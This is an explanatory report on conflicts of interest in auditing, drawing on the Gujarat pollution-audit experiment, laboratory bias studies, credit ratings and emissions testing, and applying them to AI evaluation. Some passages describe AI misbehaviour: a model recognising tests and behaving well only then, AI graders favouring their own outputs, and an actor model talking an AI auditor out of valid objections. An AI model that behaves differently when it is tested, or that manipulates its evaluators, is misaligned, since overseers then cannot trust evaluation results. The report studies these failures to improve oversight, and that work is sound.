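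That choice also made it possible to compare the same firms under both systems, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both at the same time in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed rules. A firm has the same expertise under both systems, so a lack of skill can't explain the false reports.

It is less clear whether the old auditors hid what they had found or took no samples and so had nothing to hide. The reform gave auditors the money to measure properly and a reason to report what they measured, so it probably improved both factors in DeAngelo's definition of audit quality.

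### Less pollution from the worst plants

By the final survey, average pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the difference came from water pollution. The researchers couldn't distinguish the change in air pollution from zero. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, reports a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which makes the result for air seem more certain than it is.

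The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and hardly any more plants came within the legal limits. This is probably because the regulator rarely took severe action over small violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. When inspectors found pollution at up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

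A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also increase the average difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, it fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had a history of violations.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and that the benefit of cleaner air and water was $7,300. They say these figures rest on strong assumptions and include only part of what plants spent on cutting pollution.

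### Was it the money?

The experiment doesn't show that changing who pays is enough to make auditors honest, because every plant in the reformed system got all the changes at once. There were too few plants to test each change separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If a central pool paid auditors but plants still chose them, plants would pick lenient ones. With random assignment but no backchecks, a plant could still bribe its auditor. If plants kept the right to hire, backchecks would only partly offset what auditors gain from a reputation for leniency. A higher fee on its own would probably achieve little, because an auditor could take the money and go on inventing readings.

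In the reporting condition from the economic models, random assignment lowers k, the chance that an auditor loses its client by being honest. Backchecks raise s, the chance that a false report is discovered. When the plant hires the auditor, a higher fee gives the auditor more reason to please the plant. Once the regulator controls future work, the auditor stands to lose the profit from that fee by lying, so the profit becomes part of L. But honest work in Gujarat cost auditors about 26,000 rupees more per audit, and the fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old price, so many of them can't have had much extra profit to protect.

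The paper has some weaker evidence on individual parts of the reform. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This suggests the bonus mattered, if nothing else changed for only one group at the same time. Backchecks may also have mattered by themselves. Audit firms that had recently had a backcheck at a plant in the old system became more accurate at other plants in that system, perhaps because they realised that any plant could be checked.

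A reform in Italy comes closer to testing assignment alone. Until 2011, mayors could choose their municipality's auditors, and then the government switched to a random draw. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, each municipality switched only when its current auditor's term ended, so the old and new systems ran side by side. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that random assignment led to larger budget surpluses and more debt repayment, especially where the risk of capture had been highest. The improvement was also larger when the auditor had more expertise. But she measured how towns managed their money, which is only indirect evidence of how truthfully the auditors reported.

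### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012 but needed the High Court's consent, which took another three years. Since March 2015, software has matched auditors to plants at random. Plants still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and they have no say in who audits them.

Gujarat did not carry the experiment's backchecks into policy. J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors would have their work "double-checked for accuracy". Four years later, 3ie found that officials were still reading the reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. Nobody gave 3ie a reason, though it suggested that money, staff or the influence of existing auditors might explain it. If Duflo and colleagues are right that backchecks stop plants from paying auditors on the side, the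 permanent scheme lacks one of its main protections. The 81% fall was measured in the experiment, and it can't be attributed to the system now in force because neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives figures for auditors' accuracy since 2015.

Random assignment has lasted longer. Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications* (2020) records a board order to allot that year's auditors "through randomization". Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the scheme but kept their existing rules, under which plants certify their own compliance. In August 2025, the national government issued rules that create a profession of registered environmental auditors and, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, provide for random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique, warns that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine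 the auditors' credibility.

### Would it work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, but they believe every market for outside audits has the same conflict of interest. AI evaluation clearly has it when developers choose and pay their evaluators. The remedy is harder to copy because it relied on conditions that AI often lacks.

The first is a legal limit. A dust reading is either above 150 milligrams or it isn't, so a false report of compliance is easy to define. Suppose an AI evaluator finds that a model deceives its users in 3% of difficult conversations. Usually nobody has set a limit on deception in advance, so the evaluator can report the 3% accurately and still call it reassuring. Without a limit, there also can't be a suspicious cluster of results just below it.

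Pollution is also cheap to measure again, and some AI tests share this advantage. If a test counts the hacking tasks a model completes, a second evaluator can rerun it on the same version of the model. This may repeat the original test more exactly than a college can resample a smokestack, because a smokestack's output changes from day to day. But the second evaluator also needs access from the developer, and many other findings are soft evidence, on which two careful evaluators may disagree.

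That disagreement makes a backcheck a weaker deterrent. In the earlier example, reporting a flaw cost the auditor $9m, and being caught hiding it would cost $100m. Leaving aside other ways for the flaw to come out, if there were a 20% chance of a backcheck and it always exposed the auditor, the expected cost of silence would be $20m and the auditor would report. If the backcheck could prove the concealment only 40% of the time, that would fall to $8m and the auditor would stay quiet.

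Paying evaluators for accuracy could do harm where results depend on judgement. If evaluators earn more for agreeing with a second opinion, they have a reason to guess what most evaluators would say. An evaluator who correctly spots a danger that the others miss would earn less.

The Gujarat auditors also filed more than 13,000 readings in two years, enough for honest errors to average out. An evaluator that examines a handful of AI models a year might disagree with a backcheck once or twice, which could easily be chance.

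Random assignment requires a pool of auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them wanted to join than the study needed. AI evaluators are fewer and more specialised, so choosing at random between, for example, METR and Apollo Research could assign the wrong expert. Where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for several years. That would suit AI better, and it needn't bring back the threat of dismissal as long as the developer has no say in the choice.

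Audits can also be misled by good behaviour on the day of the test. Plants in both groups knew when their auditor was coming and could switch on their pollution controls beforehand, which is why surprise visits by the colleges were useful. An AI model that can recognise a test might behave well for both the auditor and the backchecker, in which case their results would match but both would be wrong.

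Gujarat could also force plants to take part, because a court had ordered the audits and the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. Even so, honest reports changed plants' behaviour mainly where severe punishment was likely. A developer that has made only a voluntary pledge can deny access to its assigned evaluator, or release the model despite a damning report.

Finally, much of the cheating in Gujarat consisted of auditors writing down readings they had made up, as they must have known. An AI evaluator who invents test scores would probably respond to the same mixture of assignment, backchecks and pay. But an evaluator who sincerely gives a friendly developer the benefit of the doubt is more like the people psychologists have studied in laboratory experiments on biased judgement.

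## Laboratory experiments on biased judgement, in people and in AI models

Psychologists have tested accountants, forensic experts and members of the public for unintentional bias by giving them all the same evidence but telling some that they worked for one side and others that they worked for the opposing side. Participants tended to favour the side they were assigned. AI models that grade other models' work can also be biased, but the likely cause is similar training rather than loyalty.

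### Valuing a company for a buyer or a seller

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes an experiment with 139 professional auditors from one of America's Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five accounting cases that the rules didn't clearly settle. In one case, a company pays $200m for a loss-making football team whose debts exceed its assets by $12m, and records the $212m difference as an intangible asset. The researchers told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor.

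Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for an investor, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. The figures the auditors worked out themselves also leaned towards the company, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The effect is modest, but the experiment did little to create loyalty to the client. The client was imaginary, and nobody had to justify an answer to it. The auditors were also on guard against bias, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a criminal conviction. But they earned nothing for accuracy, so some may have just played the part of a helpful auditor.

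Two further experiments used real money to rule this out. Each had 112 participants in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same file about a company called E-Settle. The buyer and seller stated what they thought it was worth, and the agents commented in reports that both could read. Each agent was then told to be as impartial as possible and gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. A panel of eight accounting and finance professors had valued the company at $14m, and an agent who came within $3m of that earned an extra $3.

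| Average private valuation | Buyers' agents | Sellers' agents | Gap | Gap in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment on pay | $9.8m | $17.6m | $7.8m | 1.2 |
| Experiment on personal ties | $11.3m | $16.5m | $5.2m | 1.0 |

Paying agents for accuracy did not remove the bias. It may have reduced it, but every agent could earn the bonus, so there was no comparison group without one. The bonus was also small, at $3.

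In the experiment on pay, some agents received a flat $9. Others received a share of their client's result, or the chance of up to $10 in "future business" if the client was pleased with them. The method of payment made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations. Agents on the flat fee favoured their client even though they gained nothing by it. Moore and colleagues concluded that answering to someone with a known preference influenced private beliefs more than money did. But there were only 56 agents across three kinds of pay and two sides, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

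In the experiment on personal ties, every agent received the flat fee. Some never met their client, some sat beside the client, and some chatted with the client for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. Agents who never met their client favoured the client by $1.4m on average, compared with $3.5m for the rest, but that difference could be due to chance.

The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but they badly underestimated how much. In the experiment on pay, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13m on average, but their valuations were $4.2m below the professors'. In the experiment on personal ties, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5m of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

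The private valuations may reflect both what the agents believed and a wish to be consistent with the position they had already taken in public. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that working professionals would feel the same pressure more strongly. The agents had also seen their client's figure before giving their own. An AI evaluator who reads a developer's safety assessment before testing the model could be influenced in the same way.

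### Forensic experts

Courts often hear from psychologists and psychiatrists whom one side has hired to assess how dangerous an offender is. Real cases can't show whether being hired biases these experts, because lawyers look for experts who already seem likely to agree with them, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains. A prosecution expert might give a high score because the prosecution is paying, or might have been hired because they tend to give high scores.

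Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, used deception to separate these explanations. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review case files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. All of them scored the same four files, Big Think reported. The experts used two standard instruments for rating the risk an offender poses.

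Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts if scores followed a bell curve. The other differences were smaller, and Murrie and colleagues claim only that "some" experts showed the bias. Their experiment doesn't show whether a bonus for accuracy would have reduced it.

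This is stronger evidence of how professionals behave than the E-Settle experiments provide, because the experts were doing their usual work and believed the case was real. It also suggests that a standard scoring system doesn't guarantee impartial scores, which matters for AI evaluators who rely on written grading rules. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers later sent the experts their scores so they could compare themselves with the others, but they still didn't recognise their own bias.

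### Moral seduction

Short experiments can't show how working with the same client for years affects an auditor. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed that auditors undergo "moral seduction", in which small accommodations to a client add up without the auditor ever deciding to deceive anyone. They offered the theory to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

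Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tests on a developer's model and reasonably discards two failures because the testing software crashed. On the next model, six runs end in confusing ways, and the developer suggests that the software was at fault again. Because discarding bad runs was correct last time, the evaluator agrees and discards them too. A year later the evaluator discards 15 runs, some of which show the model behaving dangerously. Each decision looks like a small extension of the previous one, but someone who compared the third evaluation with the first would see that the evaluator's standard had fallen a long way.

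Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman describe several psychological processes that could cause this bias. People easily think of arguments for the conclusion they want. Arguments they have already made come to mind first when they next consider the question. And someone who has defended a client's position can avoid feeling like a hypocrite by coming to believe it.

Some pressures on an auditor also feel more immediate than others. The auditor knows the client personally and can picture the client's reaction to a bad report, while the people who might suffer from a lenient report are strangers. Punishment for leniency is uncertain and may be years away. In the economic models, a large enough fine can make up for a low chance of getting caught, but Moore and colleagues doubt that people weigh a distant threat against the immediate discomfort of upsetting a client in that way.

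The experiments support the theory's individual steps better than the whole theory. They show that a bias can appear within one session and that people underestimate it, but they don't show it growing over years. If it does grow, replacing an evaluator after a few years would help even if nobody had done anything wrong.

### Being chosen and being paid

A lenient auditor may know that its report is too favourable. In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés describe an experiment modelled on audits of working conditions and other social practices at suppliers. Participants, about 20 years old on average, acted as auditors. They saw imperfect evidence about whether a firm was good or bad, and gave both their belief and their report. The firm earned more from a good report, while an accurate report benefited a nonprofit organisation.

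Auditors worked under one of three arrangements, all with the same fee. In the first, the firm paid the fee and could choose between auditors after seeing how they had reported in the past. In the second, the firm still paid, but auditors were assigned at random. In the third, assignment was also random, and the fee came from a source other than the firm.

| Arrangement | Favourable reports, first study | Favourable reports, second study |
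| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm chooses and pays | 74% | 69% |
| Firm only pays | 60% | 64% |
| Firm does neither | 64% | 62% |

In the first study, auditors were more lenient when the firm both chose and paid them. Payment alone made no significant difference. The second study halved the financial advantage of being the chosen auditor, and the overall differences were no longer significant. But when the evidence suggested the firm was probably bad, auditors still called it good 42% of the time if firms could choose their auditor, compared with about 20% under the other two arrangements.

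Pensamiento and Valdés found no sign that the auditors had persuaded themselves that the firm was better. In the first study, auditors put the chance that the firm was good at 63% on average, both when firms chose and paid them and when firms did neither. Auditors whom firms paid but did not choose gave a lower average of 56%, which slightly complicates the comparison. Most of the difference in reports came from auditors who thought the firm was probably bad but reported it as good.

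Selfish calculation doesn't explain the pattern very well either. Many auditors whom firms could choose reported bad firms, although a purely selfish auditor would have called every firm good. Firms preferred auditors with lenient records, and being chosen was worth 50 tokens, nearly as much as the 60-token fee. The leniency was concentrated among auditors whom a firm had just picked and those who said they felt an obligation to it. Auditors whom the firm had passed over had just as much to gain from leniency in the next round, but they were no more lenient than auditors under random assignment. Pensamiento and Valdés therefore suspect reciprocity, the wish to return a favour.

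This seems to contradict the E-Settle experiments, where private judgements did shift. The difference may be that participants in the social audit could work out a probability from what they saw, whereas the value of a company is open to argument, which leaves more room for self-deception. Much of AI evaluation is closer to valuing a company. Both results could be true if auditors fool themselves when the evidence is vague and return favours when it is clear.

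If choosing the evaluator does more harm than paying the evaluator, a developer could keep paying for evaluations as long as somebody else made the choice. Gujarat's permanent scheme for pollution audits works this way.

Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, set up laboratory markets in which they could directly measure violations of auditor independence. When they moved the power to hire and fire auditors from managers to investors, the share of violations fell significantly and the market as a whole produced more value.

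Investors make good employers for an auditor because they lose money if they trust a false report. The people whom a dangerous AI model might harm are scattered and can't easily hire an auditor. In a later experiment that comes closer to their situation, *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, Mayhew, Obermire and Hurley (2018) had an independent third party hire the auditors and told the auditors that they were working on the investors' behalf. Audit quality rose significantly even though the third party hired at random, and it rose further when auditors with accurate records were more likely to be hired. The researchers took hiring away from the manager and reminded auditors about the investors at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much either change contributed.

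*Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* found a similar benefit from having a regulator appoint the auditor, in an experiment with 81 Chinese auditors. These laboratory results are consistent with those of the Gujarat experiment.

### When disclosure backfires

The most common response to a conflict of interest is to make people disclose it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, noted that almost every conflict-of-interest policy includes disclosure, even when it also includes other measures. Disclosure is cheap and leaves readers to decide how much to trust the source.

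Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. People who learn of an adviser's conflict generally don't discount the advice enough, and the adviser may exaggerate more after disclosing it. An adviser who expects listeners to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. Advisers may also feel entitled to take more liberties once they have given fair warning, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

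Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the listener worse off, as an invented example shows. An adviser with an undisclosed conflict overstates the value of an object by $20. The listener is slightly sceptical and takes off $5, so their estimate is $15 too high. After disclosure, the adviser overstates the value by $40. The listener now takes off $15, three times as much as before, but their error grows to $25.

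The same three researchers later tested both reasons in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and again found that disclosure could lead advisers to give more biased advice. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers who had reputations to protect, and who told clients about the value of jars of coins while having a reason to talk up one jar. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse even then, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition probably helps less in AI auditing, because the developer usually chooses the auditor and prefers a mild report.

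Not every experiment has found that disclosure does harm. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) report that some experiments suggest feedback, sanctions and social norms soften the bad effects. They distrust these favourable results, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, and that it remains dangerous in fields such as medicine. Cain helped to write the original paper, so he is not a neutral judge of the dispute. But the distinction between deliberate lies and sincere bias is important for auditors, because a reader can discount a deliberate lie but may not know what to do with a report that the evaluator sincerely believes.

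These findings don't justify hiding conflicts of interest. The advisers in these experiments could inflate a number at will, and an evaluator that must publish its methods and raw results has less freedom to do that. A regulator can also use a disclosure to reject a conflicted evaluator, which an ordinary reader can't do. But disclosing that the developer paid for a report will not make the report accurate, and the evaluator may even feel freer to be lenient after disclosing the payment.

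### AI models that judge their own work

An AI model can produce far more test answers than people can read, so an evaluator may use an AI model to grade them. The grader might come from the developer being audited, or even be the same model that produced the answers.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied language models that judged their own writing alongside text by people and other models. A grader has a self-preference bias if it scores its own text higher than text that human readers consider equally good. The researchers found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognise their own text better than chance. When they trained models to recognise their own text better, the models' self-preference increased as their recognition improved.

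Those models are now several generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed. If it persists, hiding the developer's name from the grader, a standard protection against human bias, is less effective when the grader is a model. The model may still recognise its own style. It may also favour its own text simply because the text resembles what it would have written.

Models can share errors as well as style. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far the mistakes of different models overlap. Simple agreement is a poor measure because two accurate models will agree most of the time just by being right. Their measure corrects for this, and its basic form is

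similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in its answers.

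In this example, both models are wrong at once on 5.5% of questions, instead of the 1% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If one grades the other, it will make the same mistake and approve the answer in 55% of the cases where the other is wrong, instead of 10%. The grader is 90% accurate either way, so testing only its accuracy would miss the problem.

Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, which extends the earlier finding about self-preference. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This combination is worrying because people will probably rely more on AI graders as models' errors become harder to spot.

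Hiring more evaluators won't help if they all use the same AI grader. In the earlier example, three honest evaluators who made independent mistakes had a 0.8% chance of all missing the flaw. If all three instead repeat the verdict of one AI grader that misses the flaw 20% of the time, that chance rises to 20%.

A forensic expert's bias depends on who hired the expert, so moving an evaluator's funding from the developer to the government might correct a similar bias in the evaluator. It would not correct blind spots that an AI grader shares with the model it grades, because those depend on how developers trained the two models. Using a grader that was trained differently could reduce these shared errors even if the developer pays for it, though similar training data may limit how different any two models are.

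An evaluator could test for loyalty and blind spots separately. If a grader scores the same answer differently when the evaluator attributes it to a different company, the grader is responding to the company's name, which would look more like loyalty. If the names stay hidden and a grader from another model family finds errors that the first one missed, a blind spot is more likely.

### A small test of persuasion

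An AI auditor may also notice a problem but then be persuaded by the audited system to drop its objection. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a Strange Loop Canon blog post, describes an informal simulation of 150 audits. One AI model, the actor, made a decision and presented evidence for it. A second model, the auditor, gave a private verdict. In most versions, the actor could then reply before the auditor gave its final verdict.

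In every case, the evidence fell slightly short, by design, of what the rules required. In one example, the actor wanted to certify a model that had passed its overall test but performed poorly for small businesses. The auditor objected at first. The actor admitted the weakness and argued that disclosing it and testing again later would be enough. In about one case in eight, the auditor changed its verdict to compliant, sometimes with caveats, although the actor had offered no new evidence. When the actor could not reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases.

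Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept polished explanations in place of evidence reduced these reversals from 12% to 4%. Even if half of the 150 cases included the reminder, the number of reversals would fall from only nine to three. The paper doesn't name the models, and real audits may contain fewer borderline cases. The simulation shows that such reversals can happen but is poor evidence of how often they do.

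The actor reversed the auditor's verdicts by offering a more favourable description of the same facts, much as a developer might persuade a human evaluator to call a failure a "known limitation". A shared blind spot can't explain the reversals, because the auditor had already spotted the missing evidence. No fee or future contract was at stake either.

The author suggests that an auditor should withdraw an objection only if the actor provides the missing evidence or the auditor explains why that evidence is no longer necessary. He concedes that this rule is strict, since a good explanation of old facts can be a legitimate reason to change one's mind. An evaluator could soften the rule by letting the auditor change its verdict but publishing the original objection with the final report.

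## Records from credit ratings, inspections and financial audits

Credit-rating agencies, accounting firms and garages that test car emissions have spent decades judging the customers who pay them. Their records cover millions of real decisions. But unlike in Duflo and colleagues' experiment in Gujarat, nobody assigned the payment arrangements at random, so other explanations are harder to rule out.

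### When a rating agency began charging borrowers

A company that sells bonds usually gets a rating from one or more agencies, on a scale from AAA down to D. The agencies used to charge investors for these ratings, but in the early 1970s they changed to "issuer-pays", in which the seller of the bond pays. Becker and Milbourn (2009), in *Reputation and competition*, note that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it harder to stop investors from sharing ratings they had bought.

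Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. In the four years between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P charged issuers, it gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. After it began charging them, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

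The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. It lowered the borrower's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which was worth about $51,000 a year in 1974.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If companies had become safer, both agencies should have raised their ratings and the gap between them should have stayed the same. The method can't rule out some other change at S&P in 1974. But Jiang and colleagues (2012) report in the published version that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or that had lower credit quality. An unrelated change in S&P's methods would have had to favour the same bonds by coincidence.

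Better information is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because a borrower may tell an agency under contract things that it would not tell an outsider. Bonsall argues this in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), which examines the switches at both agencies. He found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default than agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits, so he thinks the increase that Jiang and colleagues found reflected knowledge of the borrowers.

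The two sides agree that ratings rose but disagree about whether the borrowers deserved the higher ratings. The pattern across bonds is consistent with both views, because risky borrowers benefit most from an inflated rating and may also have the most useful information to share privately with the rating agency.

Investors seem to suspect that some issuer-paid ratings are too favourable. Badoer, Demiroglu and James, in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, found that investors demand higher yields when the issuer-paid rating is more favourable than one that investors paid for. James has worked as a paid expert for S&P in litigation. The three researchers disclose this and say it did not affect their conclusions.

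Ratings can also become more generous and more informative at the same time. Suppose an agency adds half a notch to every rating (a notch is one step on the scale, such as from BBB to BBB+) but gets better at telling strong borrowers from weak ones. Investors who compare bonds are better off, but a pension fund that may buy anything rated BBB or above is now taking more risk than its rules were meant to allow.

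An AI evaluator under contract to a developer could write milder reports but also have better access to the developer, so a study that measured only how mild the reports were would leave out the benefit of that access.

### A third rating agency

By the 1990s the main agencies all charged issuers, so researchers later studied what happened when issuers had more agencies to choose from. Fitch, an old but much smaller agency, grew quickly after a French investor bought it in 1997. Its share of corporate bond ratings rose from around 10% in the mid-1990s to about a third a decade later. The share grew much more in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare those industries.

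As Fitch's share of an industry grew, Moody's and S&P gave companies in that industry higher ratings. Ratings also tracked bond yields less closely than before, and share prices fell further when an agency downgraded a company, which suggests that the companies had not become safer. A lower standard would explain the bigger falls, since a company would have to be in worse shape to be downgraded. The published version, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), adds that ratings became worse at predicting default.

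This fits the theory that issuers shop for the most generous agency. Becker and Milbourn instead emphasise that an agency protects its reputation only if that reputation will earn it large profits later, and that competition reduces those profits.

In Acemoglu's model, competition made auditors more honest because they had less to lose if one client dismissed them. If Becker and Milbourn are right, bond raters were influenced more by the fear of losing every client in a scandal than by the fear of losing one, and competition weakened that greater fear.

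Becker and Milbourn tried to rule out the possibility that Fitch grew fastest in industries where ratings were going to rise anyway. They found no link between Fitch's market share and an industry's profits or demand for debt. They also predicted Fitch's later share of each industry from its 1995 share, so that events after 1995 couldn't affect their measure of competition. They think these checks make their findings more credible.

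Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, repeated the analysis but controlled for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. If they are right, the original result reflects the kind of industry in which Fitch succeeded rather than an effect of competition.

Evidence from other rating markets is also mixed. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that when S&P began rating insurance companies, the ratings from A.M. Best, previously a monopolist, became more informative. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did.

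Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, suggested in a 2007 memorandum that competition might penalise good ratings, according to *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he may have been right.

### Garages that compete for drivers

Emissions tests, unlike credit ratings, have no investors who want an accurate result. The driver wants the car to pass, and the people who breathe the fumes are not customers. In New York State, licensed private garages do the testing, and the state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Because garages can't compete on price, they can instead attract drivers by making the test easier to pass.

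The test fee is small compared with what a loyal customer spends on repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate that servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year. It also reports that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

Researchers analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010, and counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each additional rival raised the chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points, or by 0.09 after adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional rival meant that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead.

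Garages in busy areas might pass more cars for innocent reasons, such as seeing better cars or having shorter queues and more time to fix small faults before a test. Bennett and colleagues tried to rule this out by using a difference in how the test treated older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but the computer must then rerun several self-checks while the car is driven. Cars from model year 2000 or earlier could pass with two checks unfinished, but newer cars were allowed only one, so cheating was harder with them.

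Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones, although shorter queues should have raised both.

Another check is less convincing. Some cities, universities and utilities run garages that test only their own vehicles and so have no customers to lose. Bennett and colleagues expected that pass rates at these garages would not rise with the number of garages nearby, but the estimates imply that they fell by about 0.8 points for each garage nearby, a much larger change than the rise at ordinary garages. Something else about areas with many garages must affect these pass rates, so they are a poor guide to how ordinary garages would behave without competition.

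*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, using 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. Between 2015 and 2024, the government let additional inspection firms into 13 local markets, which ranged from monopolies to markets with several competitors.

After a rival station arrived, the emissions pass rate at existing stations rose about 5 percentage points from 90%, halving the share of cars they rejected. Pass rates for the whole inspection, which also covers brakes and lights, rose by nearly 10 points. The increase began about six months before the rival opened, when the existing stations knew it was coming.

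Barahona and colleagues compared the same car at the same station before and after, so a change in the mix of cars can't explain the result. Fine-particle pollution in these markets rose by about 20%, which suggests the extra passes were undeserved. But there were only 13 such markets, and the estimates were smaller and less precise when the researchers did not allow each station its own trend over time.

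The effect was largest where a single firm had served the whole market. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the tiny effect in New York, where most drivers already had many garages nearby. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which also has many competing stations, they found almost no effect there either.

The Chilean result also helps to separate the effect of payment from the effect of choice. Drivers paid the station both before and after the rival arrived, and each firm's contract with the government set its price. Stations had no other business to win from drivers because they were not allowed to do repairs. The only change was that a disappointed driver could go to another firm. The result therefore supports the laboratory finding by Pensamiento and Valdés that being chosen matters more than being paid.

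### Accounting firms and consulting fees

Listed companies nearly always pay their own auditors, so researchers can't easily compare them with companies whose auditors are paid by someone else. Instead, researchers compare companies that pay their auditors more with companies that pay less. This became easier in 2001, when American companies had to start disclosing what they paid their auditors for the audit and for other services, such as consulting.

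In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) compared about 3,000 of the first fee disclosures with the companies' accruals, which are revenues and costs that a company records before or after the cash changes hands. Accruals involve estimates, so managers can use them to move profit from one year to another. Companies that bought more consulting from their auditors had larger unexplained accruals and were more likely to just meet or beat the profit that analysts had forecast.

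DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied which of more than a thousand financially distressed companies received a going-concern opinion, the auditor's public warning that a company might not survive the next year. Consulting fees, audit fees and total fees made no significant difference to whether a company received one.

The two results could both be true. Accruals are open to argument, so an auditor can accept a generous estimate without anyone noticing. A going-concern opinion is a yes-or-no decision, and if the company collapses a few months after a clean report, everyone can see that the auditor gave no warning. Consulting fees might therefore make auditors more lenient about accruals but not about going-concern opinions.

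But unexplained accruals are also a poor measure of auditor leniency. A company that is growing fast or has just bought a competitor tends to have unusual accruals and to need consultants, whether or not its auditor is lenient. In *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that Frankel and colleagues' result depended on how accruals were measured, and they found no systematic evidence that auditors had lost their independence.

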